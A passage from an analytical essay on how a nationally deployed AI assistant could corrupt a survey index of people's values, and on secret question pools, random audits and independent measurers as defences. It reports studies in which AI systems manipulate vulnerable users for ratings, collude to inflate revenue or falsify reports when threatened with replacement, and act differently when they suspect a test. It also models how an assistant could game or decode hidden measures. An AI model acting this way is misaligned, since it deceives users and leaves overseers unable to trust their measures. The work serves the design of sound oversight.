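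Not everyone rewards a chatbot for encouraging a harmful plan, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-style conversations with two kinds of user. Vulnerable users, whose backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, gave good ratings for encouragement, while independent users did not. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still treating everyone else properly. With that share, an inspector who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

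The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Williams and colleagues tried using a language model to remove bad conversations from the training data. This helped somewhat, but in some settings the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead. When they gave trained models a private space to reason in, some of the reasoning looked like a strategy for manipulating the user. More often, the models found justifications for whatever training had rewarded. An assistant trained on a steady index might similarly produce sincere-looking reasons for its stock phrases, so asking it to explain itself may not reveal the masking.

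A milder version of the same failure occurred in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon posted examples of the model praising poor ideas and endorsing their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. On 2 May the company said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

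OpenAI also describes how the update passed its checks. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release. Users' approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. The expert testers were right, which fits Campbell's advice to distrust a number that contradicts what experienced observers say.

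The flattery was so obvious that the public noticed it within days. A slight change in how an assistant describes success would be much harder to notice, and users might like it. OpenAI's explanation rests on its own review of several changes made together, so it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

Sharma and colleagues' January 2026 study of Claude found that real users also tend to approve of conversations that could distort their beliefs or judgment. The ratings came from a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations, which the researchers also searched for signs that a distortion had happened. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average when users appeared to have acted or judged against their own values, partly because the signs of such distortion often included regret.

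Users thus seem to give lower ratings to conversations when they recognise the harm, and higher ratings to some harmful conversations when they don't. This is a problem for measuring value change, because someone whose values have really shifted will usually judge the conversation by the new ones. Sharma and colleagues had ratings only for whole conversations, and couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a different reply.

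In the main sample, the researchers found signs that a false belief had taken hold in 0.048% of conversations and signs of a distorted action in 0.018%. They found no clear case of a distorted value judgment, but their method depended on users expressing regret or recognition within the same conversation. Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether it rose because of a change in the assistant, its users or the kind of person who leaves ratings. A regulator who used that share as an indicator would face the same uncertainty, even if no one had tried to influence it.

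Sharma and colleagues also found some evidence against a simple link from ratings to behaviour. Developers often train assistants with a preference model, a program that scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to select among them. Selecting from more replies barely changed the rate of disempowering ones, so the preference model gave little protection but was much less harmful than the raw ratings would suggest. It had been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset the bias in raw approval.

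### Agents with a target

In the experiments on ratings, a system's behaviour changed over many rounds of training, but an agent that understands its situation may respond to a measure straight away. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents run six simulated companies that grow, roast and sell coffee. Eight recent models took turns running one of the two roasting companies for 90 simulated days and were told to earn as much net income as possible. The researchers saw no misconduct. None of the eight traded with the rival roaster or sent it a message.

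Sugiura and colleagues then gave both roasters a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days, more than any model had reached in that time without a target. They told each agent that it would be replaced if it missed the target, that revenue was the only measure that counted, and that it could decide how to reach the target. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster, and the researchers varied the model that ran the other.

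GPT-6 Astra, running one of two rival companies, proposed that they sell each other coffee at inflated prices so that both could record the sales as revenue. When a second copy of GPT-6 Astra ran the rival, each company sold the other 30 kg at about 60 times the market price and recorded $30,000 of revenue. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused every such offer, on the grounds that the revenue would have no economic substance.

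In a second experiment, the target was $8,000 of net income. An overpriced exchange could meet this target too, because each company recorded a profit on what it sold and kept what it had bought on its books at the inflated price. The researchers ran the experiment with and without a correction that marked leftover stock down to market prices at the end. The table shows in how many of three runs the companies made an overpriced exchange.

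| Model running the rival | Revenue target | Income target, no correction | Income target, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correction made inflated exchanges rare, but the two copies of GPT-6 Astra began manipulating the figures that the correction relied on. Towards the end of the period, they stopped selling their better coffee to shops and sold it to each other at the highest price the correction allowed.

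The target damaged the business as well as the accounts, as in Campbell's second claim. In one run without the correction, a roaster turned down orders from both shops, and customers went without coffee. The roaster refused the orders because filling them would have used up its overpriced stock, which kept a false profit on its books.

Adding one sentence to the instructions, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, eliminated the inflated trades. The agents then tried to reach the target by legitimate means, such as selling below cost, which still sacrifices profit to raise the one number that counts. This result is encouraging for cases where a developer can name the misconduct in advance. Masking is harder to name in advance because it leaves no evidence as clear as a theft valued at $49.

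Sugiura and colleagues introduced the target and the threat of replacement together, so their comparison doesn't show which one mattered. GPT-6 Astra may have acted to keep its role, or it may have followed an instruction to reach the target by any means. Only the first would be evidence that AI systems protect themselves from correction.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, put more weight on the threat. They had four models act as a company's financial manager and report its results for five years. They told the models that they would be dismissed if losses continued, and suggested that nobody might be fully checking their work. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three. Each model was run five times. All 40 reports on profitable years were accurate, but 31 of the 60 reports on years with a loss showed a false profit.

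The number of false reports rose as the losses continued, from 7 of 20 in the first bad year to 10 in the second and 14 in the third. GLM-4.5 reported the first loss accurately in every run, while DeepSeek-V3.1 falsified three of its five reports that year. The accurate reports on profitable years show that the models could do the arithmetic. But the threat of dismissal applied in all five years, so comparing good years with bad ones can't show whether the models falsified reports to avoid dismissal or because they generally tend to give the board good news.

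### How much staged experiments can show

Most of this evidence comes from small or staged settings. Krueger, Carroll and their colleagues programmed the users' susceptibility into their simulations. Williams and colleagues used a language model to supply all the ratings. Sugiura and colleagues told their agents that only the target mattered, and ran each condition three times. Experiments like these can show that a system will use an opportunity to distort a measure, but not how often such opportunities arise or how often ordinary systems take them.

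No experiment has tested an AI system on a national indicator of values. The nearest measures in these studies are clicks, thumbs-up ratings and company accounts, which all respond to a system's behaviour much faster than a population's survey answers do. An agent in the coffee simulation could see its revenue rise the day after a sale. An assistant trained on a yearly index would have to learn from a small, delayed effect that is hard to separate from those of recessions, elections and other events, so training on the published figure alone might produce no masking for many years.

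That defence disappears if the developer gives the assistant faster feedback, for example from a model that predicts survey answers from conversations. Faster feedback makes the index useful for improving the assistant, but also easier to corrupt.

The objection has less force against training on ratings, because GPT-4o was a real product and the people who approved of potentially distorting conversations with Claude were real users. These cases show that users' approval can reward flattery and dependence, but not that it rewards an assistant for making a population's values look steadier than they are.

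Small experiments can also understate a problem. Krueger and colleagues saw the extra change in readers only with their more accurate recommenders, and today's assistants are far more capable than Llama-3-8B. But more capable systems don't always behave worse. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most money in the main coffee simulation and refused to inflate its revenue, while GPT-6 Astra came a close second and proposed the fraud. A regulator therefore can't use an assistant's ability, or a rival product's conduct, to infer whether the assistant would distort an index.

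Researchers could run a closer test without waiting for a national index by splitting a few thousand volunteers between two versions of an assistant and rewarding only the first version for keeping its users' questionnaire answers steady. If the first group gave steadier answers but their choices about money, work and time changed just as much as the second group's over the following year, the assistant would probably have learned to mask the changes.

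Existing evidence suggests that whether an AI system would corrupt the indicators used to watch it depends on whether it has a reward or an aim tied to the score. Without either, it may disturb the index by accident, but there is no reason to expect it to make the index look better. Once a reward exists, some systems will distort a measure when that is easier than improving what it stands for, and they can do so without planning to deceive anyone. The evidence is strongest for training on people's approval. The evidence for selection comes from simple simulations, and the evidence for a system's own wish to avoid correction comes from staged scenarios that have other explanations. None of this evidence shows how large the distortion of a value index would be. Developers can also create such a reward by accident, as OpenAI did when it added users' ratings to GPT-4o's training and had no test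 for flattery.

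## Secret and changing measures

A developer may never be sure that it has removed every reward tied to the index. The statistical office can still make the index hard to target by keeping what it will measure secret from both people and the assistant.

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea of keeping measures secret to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study a whole subject if they didn't know which part they would be examined on. The paper also cites Bevan and Hood, who saw English hospitals gaming published performance indicators and in 2004 called for more randomness in how the health service judged them, at the expense of transparency. American law schools also gamed a published formula, the one used for the *U.S. News* rankings. Some cut their full-time intake to raise the median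 admission score, or created jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment figure. The magazine later signalled that it would stop revealing every detail of its method.

### Twenty questions from a pool of 200

Suppose the office in the imaginary country keeps a hidden pool of 200 questions about success and care for others, and draws 20 at random for each year's survey. The assistant can bend a question, which means steadying people's answers to it through a direct path. For each question it bends, the assistant loses 3 units of reward, and it gains 10 units if the survey includes that question.

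If the office announces the 20 questions in advance, the assistant bends all of them, for a net gain of 7 units each. If the office keeps them secret, any one question has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing, so the expected gain from bending it is 1 unit. This is less than the cost, so the assistant bends none.

Secrecy wastes effort aimed at particular questions, but it doesn't reduce the reward for real improvement in the same way. If an assistant changes people's values less, their answers to all 200 questions, including whichever 20 the office draws, will change less.

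Now suppose that bending a question costs 0.5 instead of 3.

| Cost of bending a question | Questions announced | Questions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | bends 20, net gain 140 | bends none |
| 0.5 | bends 20, net gain 190 | bends all 200, net gain 100 |

At the lower cost, an expected gain of 1 is enough for the assistant to bend the whole pool. Secrecy then makes things worse, because the index is as distorted as if the office had announced the questions, and the assistant has also changed how people talk about ten times as many subjects. The office could enlarge the pool, but it would need more than 400 questions to make bending not worthwhile, and there are a limited number of ways to ask people about success and kindness. For the same reason, an assistant could guess much of a hidden pool without seeing it.

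Raising the reward has the same effect as lowering the cost of influence. If the cost returned to 3 but the reward for each question rose from 10 to 40, the assistant would bend everything.

The calculation also assumes that the assistant has to distort the answers to each question separately. Suppose instead that the 200 questions cover 20 topics with ten questions each, and that one way of talking about success steadies all ten answers on that topic for a loss of 3. The survey will include one of those ten questions on average, so the expected gain is 10 and the distortion is worthwhile again. A long list of similar questions therefore gives much less protection than its length suggests.

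An assistant that knows nothing about the survey, and only learns from the results, would come to behave in much the same way. On average, only two of this year's 20 questions return next year, so training does little to strengthen a habit that keeps people's answers to one question stable. Instead, it strengthens habits that keep their answers stable in general, such as real restraint or teaching people a stock view of themselves.

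### When to announce the test

Secrecy can also fail with people. Lazear (2006) showed this in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* by comparing high-stakes exams with efforts to deter speeding. On a 100-mile road with enough police to watch 10 miles and a fine of 50, drivers who don't know where the police are face an expected fine of 5 per mile for speeding. If they gain 3 per mile from speeding, they slow down everywhere, so the police should stay hidden. If they gain 8 per mile, they speed everywhere, and the police would do better to announce their positions so that drivers slow down on at least those 10 miles.

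Similarly, pupils who learn easily will study the whole syllabus for a hidden test, but those who find learning hard may decide that none of it is worth the effort. Lazear concluded that the second group needs concentrated incentives, which means telling them exactly what the test requires.

Lazear's examiner wants the effort that the test brings out, whereas the statistical office doesn't want any masking, so the advice about when to hide a measure is reversed. A hidden exam works well when studying is easy, because pupils then study everything. If masking is easy, a hidden index works badly, because the AI system would mask everything the index might include.

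Audits that look for masking are closer to the police patrols, since they are meant to deter it. Suppose the office can closely examine one topic in ten each year, that masking a topic is worth 3 to the developer, and that the penalty for getting caught is 20. If the office spreads secret audits evenly over all topics, the expected penalty is 2, which is too low to deter masking. The office could instead pick half the topics by lot and announce that all its audits will fall there. The expected penalty on those topics rises to 4, which outweighs the gain from masking. The other half have no protection that year, but could be picked in a new draw the next year. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, found that random bursts of intense surveillance like this can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime.

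### Why opaque rewards may not balance an AI system

Ederer and colleagues made the most careful case for secrecy about rewards, by extending Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. A manager wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. Under a published pay formula, the worker concentrates on the easier task. Ederer and colleagues proved that when pay is transparent and rises in a straight line with measured performance, the manager can't get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks, even by offering a choice of formulas.

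They propose that the manager commit in advance to choosing randomly between two formulas, so that the worker doesn't know which one will apply. Suppose one formula pays 3 for each hour on task A and 1 for each hour on task B, and the other reverses the rates. A worker who spends ten hours on A will earn either 30 or 10, while one who divides the time equally will earn 20 for certain. Both earn 20 on average, so a worker who dislikes risk will divide the time equally.

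Opaque pay formulas work only under certain conditions. Ederer and colleagues found that some transparent formula beats any opaque one if the worker has no private knowledge about the tasks or doesn't dislike risk enough, or if the manager doesn't much need the effort to be balanced. An opaque formula can do better when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when the worker strongly dislikes risk and the manager can measure performance accurately. Even then, the manager has to pay the worker for bearing the risk.

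The first condition probably holds for the national assistant, since the office doesn't know which answers are easiest for it to bend. The condition about risk is doubtful, because developers usually train AI systems to get the highest average reward, and to such a system an even chance of 30 or 10 is worth the same as a certain 20. If A is even slightly easier, it will put everything into A.

Selection between versions could be worse still, because if some versions specialise in A, some in B and some divide their effort, one group of specialists always scores highest, whichever formula the developer draws. A developer could create something like a dislike of risk by making the penalty rise with the square of measured drift. An even chance of 0 or 10 points of drift would then carry an average penalty of 50, compared with 25 for a steady 5 points.

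The question pool works only if masking takes a lot of effort. It doesn't depend on attitudes to risk, because most of the effort put into skewing the answers to hidden questions is wasted.

### Schedules that people learn

A measure can change constantly and still be predictable. In the United States, many particulate air pollution monitors run only one day in six, because staff must collect and analyse the filters by hand. According to government figures from 1993, a site cost about $21,000 a year on that schedule and $41,000 if it ran every day. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the calendar of monitoring days before each year begins.

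*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to measure pollution on the other five days. Around these monitors, particulate pollution was on average 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and it almost disappeared after a spell of clean air.

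Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared when a one-day-in-six monitor closed. Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle, so the pattern is hard to explain except as a response to the monitoring schedule. Some of the response seems to have come from local governments, which face penalties if their county exceeds the limit. On days when the monitors were running, cities were 10% more likely to issue warnings asking residents to pollute less.

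A random schedule would have been harder to exploit, but the agency judged that it would cost too much to administer. The fixed schedule also gave figures that looked representative, because monitors that sample every sixth day cover each day of the week equally over time. This protects against accidental bias, but not against people who can predict the sampling days.

People can also learn a pattern without being given a schedule. Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era*, studied state tests in American schools under the No Child Left Behind law. Students did better on questions about skills that had made up a larger part of the test in earlier years, which suggests that teachers had concentrated on those skills.

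The office therefore has to give every question an equal chance of being drawn. If it favours one question, so that it appears in four years out of ten, the assistant's expected gain from bending that question is 4. That is more than the 3 it would lose by bending it, so it will bend it. An AI system that has read every past survey would notice the pattern sooner than a teacher would.

Interview dates need the same care. If the office surveyed people every October, the assistant could limit its masking to the weeks around then. This would work especially well for short-lived influence, such as the effect that faded within half an hour in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. If the office instead interviewed people on random dates throughout the year, the assistant could not time its masking this way.

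### How a secret leaks through its use

Suppose the office keeps the same 20 secret questions every year instead of drawing new ones. Each result that affects the assistant's reward then reveals a little about which questions they are. If a version of the assistant skews half of the 200 questions in the pool and the score moves, at least one secret question is in that half. Repeated halving finds a secret question in at most eight steps, so 160 such results are enough to find all 20.

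With one result a year, that search would take 160 years, and sampling error would make it longer. But if a developer gave the assistant a predicted score after every conversation, as in the previous section's example, 160 results could take minutes. Training that keeps whatever raised the score does the same search more slowly and clumsily, even if nobody intends it.

Data scientists know this problem from competitions. On the website Kaggle, contestants build prediction models and submit them for scoring against data that only the organisers can see. They use the score to revise their model, then submit it again. At the end, the organisers score the best entries on a second hidden dataset that nobody has used. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, note that comparing the two sets of scores often reveals significant overfitting: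 contestants had fitted their models to quirks of the first dataset, even though they had never seen it.

The same paper calculates how many questions someone can safely ask of a hidden dataset when each question may depend on earlier answers. If the keeper of the data replies with exact averages, the number of safe questions grows only in proportion to the number of people in the dataset. If the keeper adds a little random noise to each reply, it grows roughly with the square of the number of people, so doubling the dataset allows about four times as many questions instead of twice as many. The noise helps because it hides how much any one person's data contributed to the reply.

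Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, went further with a method called Thresholdout, which says as little as possible. A developer could use it to check a model that predicts survey answers from conversations. The developer would train the model on one group of respondents, and the office would keep a second group hidden. The procedure for each check is:

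1. Thresholdout compares the model's average result in the two groups.
2. If they differ by less than a set amount, such as 0.01 plus some noise, it returns the figure for the open group, which the developer already had.
3. If they differ by more, it returns a noisy version of the hidden figure and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

A developer who isn't overfitting learns almost nothing about the hidden group and can keep checking against it. The number of safe checks can grow exponentially with the group's size, as long as the number of checks that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size.

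The formal guarantee requires too many respondents for a national survey. By the paper's formula, 100 checks accurate to within 10 points on a 100-point scale, with 95% confidence, would require about 1.4 million hidden respondents, even if the office stopped after the first failure. That figure allows for the most damaging questions anyone could ask, and ordinary use would leak less information. But an office with 2,000 respondents would still have to rely on judgment, without a formal guarantee.

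Thresholdout also solves a narrower problem than masking. It ensures that a result found in a hidden sample holds for the population the sample came from. If the assistant has taught the whole population a stock answer, that answer would pass this check, as it would pass a supervised retest.

Textbooks recommend the simpler precaution of using each set of data only once. The office could divide its 2,000 respondents among 20 checks, but with only 100 people in each, the standard error would rise from about 0.45 points to 2. Interviewing 2,000 new people for every check would avoid that but cost twenty times as much.

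### Tests and ordinary life

A secret measure is useful only if the assistant can't tell when it is being measured. Models' ability to tell has become a serious problem for developers who test them in staged situations. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema points out that models have become more aware of being tested as their general abilities have grown. In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) that Chinese models were close to American ones in this awareness, though they had shown almost none until a few months earlier. Monitoring models in ordinary use is also getting harder, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

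It is less clear how much the awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected one of its choices, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that the company did little to estimate how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

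*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a task that left room for cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers a single task, and a model that is told about a test may behave differently from one that only suspects one.

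A survey of the population avoids much of this difficulty because it measures people rather than the assistant. In March, Ana asks the assistant for advice about a job offer, and in October the office interviews her. The March conversation contains no sign of a test because the office hasn't yet decided whom to interview. An assistant that behaved well only when it suspected a test would behave as usual with Ana, and the office could find any change in her values.

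The advantage is weaker when the assistant learns who is in the sample. If Ana forwards her invitation and asks what it is about, the assistant can influence her before the interview and leave everyone else alone. In a country of 40 million adults, it would then have to influence only the 2,000 in the sample. The office should therefore leave as little time as possible between the invitation and the interview. The office also loses the advantage if it tries to save money by replacing real users with invented ones, because that is a staged test again.

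A model can also mistake reality for a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which a model attacked real people during a security test, and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that such people were part of the simulation. An AI system operating in the real world therefore may not behave as though its actions were real.

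### What changing the questions costs

The index is meant to compare one year with another, and changing the questions makes that harder because people agree with some statements more readily than others. If the average answers to the 200 questions have a standard deviation of 10 points, the scores from two random sets of 20 will typically differ by about 3 points even if nobody's values have changed. A real change of 1 or 2 points would be indistinguishable from this variation.

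The office can remove most of the problem by asking all 200 questions once at the start, spread over a large sample, and then comparing later answers to each question with its starting value. This works only as long as the questions keep their meaning. The first survey also has to happen before the assistant has spread through the country, or the starting values will already include some of its influence.

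It also helps to repeat a fixed core of questions. For example, the office could ask the same ten questions every year and draw another ten at random. The core gives an unbroken series, although the assistant will soon know it and can distort it. If the core has moved by 1 point since the start and the changing questions by 4, the assistant may be masking change on the questions it can predict. Seidman and Couzens exposed the false theft figures in Washington in a similar way, when two series that used to move together diverged. The comparison won't reveal the distortion if the assistant has distorted the whole pool of questions.

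Secrecy also creates political problems. People trust official statistics partly because outsiders can read the questions, object to loaded wording and repeat the work. A company penalized for its score will want to know what went into it, and a court may agree that the company should be told. A government with a secret index could also choose questions that make its own policy look successful. Goodhart warned that the authority that sets a target wants to claim success, and secrecy would make that easier.

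The office could avoid much of this drawback, because in the example the protection comes mainly from drawing the questions at random. If it published all 200 questions, each would still have a 1 in 10 chance of appearing, and at a cost of 3 the assistant would still bend none. Critics could examine every question for as long as they liked. The office could then draw the questions in a public lottery a few days before the interviews, so there would be no secret to leak before then.

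Publishing the pool of measures makes it easier for the assistant to distort all of them when influencing each one takes little effort, because it no longer has to guess what the pool contains. This matters less if the assistant could have guessed well anyway, and for an index about two familiar values, it probably could have.

Some details, such as the weight of each question in the final score, may have to stay secret for longer. The office can disclose these afterwards, as examiners do with old exam papers. To prove that it didn't change the weights after seeing the results, it could publish a digital fingerprint of them in advance. This is a short code that anyone can later check against the full document. If the document includes a long random number to prevent guessing, nobody can work out its contents from the code.

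Releasing the results late would also slow the leak, because the developer would have to train today's assistant on an older version's scores. But the developer would learn about real harm just as late. If values were drifting by 5 points a year and the office waited two years to publish, they would drift another 10 points before anyone outside the office could respond.

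## Independent measurers and checks against a second source

Secret questions and random draws protect the index only if the office that runs them wants an accurate figure. In the imaginary country, the developer might pay for the survey and switch to another supplier if it disliked the results. The government might have put the assistant in every school and want the survey to show that nobody's values changed as a result. The office might also use the assistant to interview people or score their answers. Campbell recommended outside evaluators, but an evaluator from outside the company can still answer to a minister, and one independent of both can still depend on the assistant to do the work.

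### Auditors paid by the polluters

The best evidence on how to pay measurers comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories that could cause serious pollution have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. This happened even though the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for a false report.

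Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They moved about half the plants, chosen at random, to a system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
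3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges never audited plants of this class, so they had no customers to please.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

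The researchers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors in that system had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but 59% of the repeat readings were over the limit. The table shows how many readings fell just inside the limit (75% to 100% of it).

| System | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
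| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors had reported pollution just under the limit at most plants, much as police in Washington had valued thefts at just under $50. Across all pollutants, about 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced this false reporting by about 80%, although the table shows that some remained.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the pool paid them. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

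About six months after the last audits, a separate survey also found that pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

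The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues also argue that each change depends on the others to work. If nobody repeated the readings, a factory could get around the fixed fee by bribing the auditor, and repeat readings would deter little if lenient auditors still won more customers.

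The bonus in this case depended on the difference between two readings, not on whether the plant looked clean, so an auditor who reported too little pollution lost money. Attaching money to the measurement therefore made it more accurate, although Campbell's law would seem to predict the opposite.

The imaginary country could copy much of this. It could charge every AI developer a levy, use the money to pay survey firms, and assign the firms to regions at random. A second team could then re-interview a random 400 of the 2,000 respondents. If a person's two scores typically differ by 10 points, the average difference between the teams has a standard error of 0.5 points. The second team would therefore probably catch a survey firm that skewed its results by 2 points.

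Like a supervised retest, re-interviews would not expose an assistant that had taught respondents a stock answer, because the second interviewer would still rely on what people say about themselves. By contrast, the colleges in Gujarat went back to the chimney and measured the smoke.

### State and national tests in Texas

A second source that uses a different method can detect more. In Texas in the 1990s, students had to pass the state's test to graduate from high school, and scores affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

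Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared these scores with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that samples students across the country. Texas teachers gave the state test to their own students, and each year the state published the questions and then wrote very similar ones. The national assessment used trained administrators and had no consequences for students or schools. Each student answered only some of its questions, so it could cover more of the subject.

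Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On the national assessment, they rose by 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of colour, much as they did in the rest of the country. The gap between Black and white students shrank substantially on the state test but grew slightly on the national one.

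Some of the improvement was real, since fourth-grade mathematics scores on the national assessment rose clearly faster in Texas than in the country as a whole. Klein and colleagues thought the rest could plausibly have come from schools spending a great deal of time practising the state test's particular kinds of question, though they did not claim to have proved it. Students may try less hard on a test with no consequences, but that can't explain why the two tests showed such different gains if students try equally little every year.

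The comparison didn't end the argument about Texas. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* recounts that Klein and colleagues' paper came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election and seemed to contradict another team at the same research organisation, RAND, which had praised the state's gains on the national assessment. Klein and colleagues replied that the teams had asked different questions and used different methods.

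They also gave three outside tests to about 2,000 fifth graders at 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state tests. The table compares the schools' average scores.

| Pair of tests | Correlation between school averages |
|---|---|
| State mathematics and state reading | 0.85 |
| Outside mathematics and outside practical science | 0.71 |
| State mathematics and outside mathematics | 0.02 |

A school official who compared the state mathematics scores with the state reading scores would have found that they agreed very closely. Both tests were open to the same influences, so their agreement was no evidence that either was right. For individual students, the state and outside mathematics tests still had a correlation of 0.46, so teachers could learn something about their pupils from the state test, but almost nothing about which schools taught well. The 20 schools came from one part of Texas,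 and Klein and colleagues warned against assuming that other schools were similar.

The statistical office could make the official's mistake by checking its index against another survey that uses the same online panel. The same assistants would screen the invitations and help with the answers in both surveys.

### Argentine prices and lights at night

In Argentina, the government corrupted the indicator. In January 2007, as inflation became a political problem, the government took control of the national statistics institute and dismissed the people who calculated the consumer price index. According to *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021), it had also tried to identify the shops that the institute sampled. Officials could then have put pressure on those shops alone.

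In *Online and Official Price Indexes*, Cavallo (2013) built a second measure of inflation from supermarket websites. A program recorded the price of every product on sale each day, and Cavallo combined the prices using the official weight for each category. Between October 2007 and March 2011, prices at the country's largest supermarket rose by an average of 20.14% a year, while the comparable official figure was 8.38%.

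Cavallo applied the online method in four other countries to show that it worked. In Chile, annual inflation averaged 3.00% online and 3.19% in official figures. In Venezuela, the figures were 27.43% and 29.38%. The online and official figures also matched closely in Brazil and Colombia. In Argentina, Cavallo found similarly high inflation at a second supermarket, and even among goods whose prices the government had fixed for a time.

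Argentina's government could not interfere with a program that read public websites from abroad, but in February 2011 it sent several economists at home letters that imposed large fines and threatened jail if they kept publishing their own estimates. Cavallo's later slides date the deception from 2007 to 2015, so it continued for years after outsiders had exposed it. The factories in Gujarat cleaned up because a regulator could punish them, but in Argentina the government responsible for the deception was also the one that would have had to punish it.

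Argentina's officials seem to have concentrated on the consumer price index, the figure that people watched. They allowed a less familiar price measure, the one used to calculate economic growth, to rise faster. Cavallo suggests that this did them little political harm because the media and the public rarely follow that measure.

Satellites provide a similar check on reported economic growth in many countries at once. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported growth with the brightness of lights at night, which tends to increase as an economy grows. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, the study covered 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth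 of 2% would be reported as 2.7%.

The estimate is an average, so it can't show whether a particular government lied in a particular year. But the exaggeration appeared where one would expect it, in figures that are hard for others to check. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez said that autocracies inflate public investment and government spending but avoid inflating foreign trade, which the trading partner also records. A second source may protect the figures it covers but push falsification towards the rest.

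### Pressure on American statisticians

A measurer's independence can also weaken when no figure has been proven false. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after a weak jobs report, and accused her without evidence of manipulating the numbers. She did not get her job back, and the nominee to replace her "appeared notably compliant", according to *Trump's data wrecking ball has echoes of Greek tragedy*, a commentary from the Swiss business school IMD. Later commissioners know that they can be fired for an unwelcome figure, and police commanders in Washington had worked under a similar threat.

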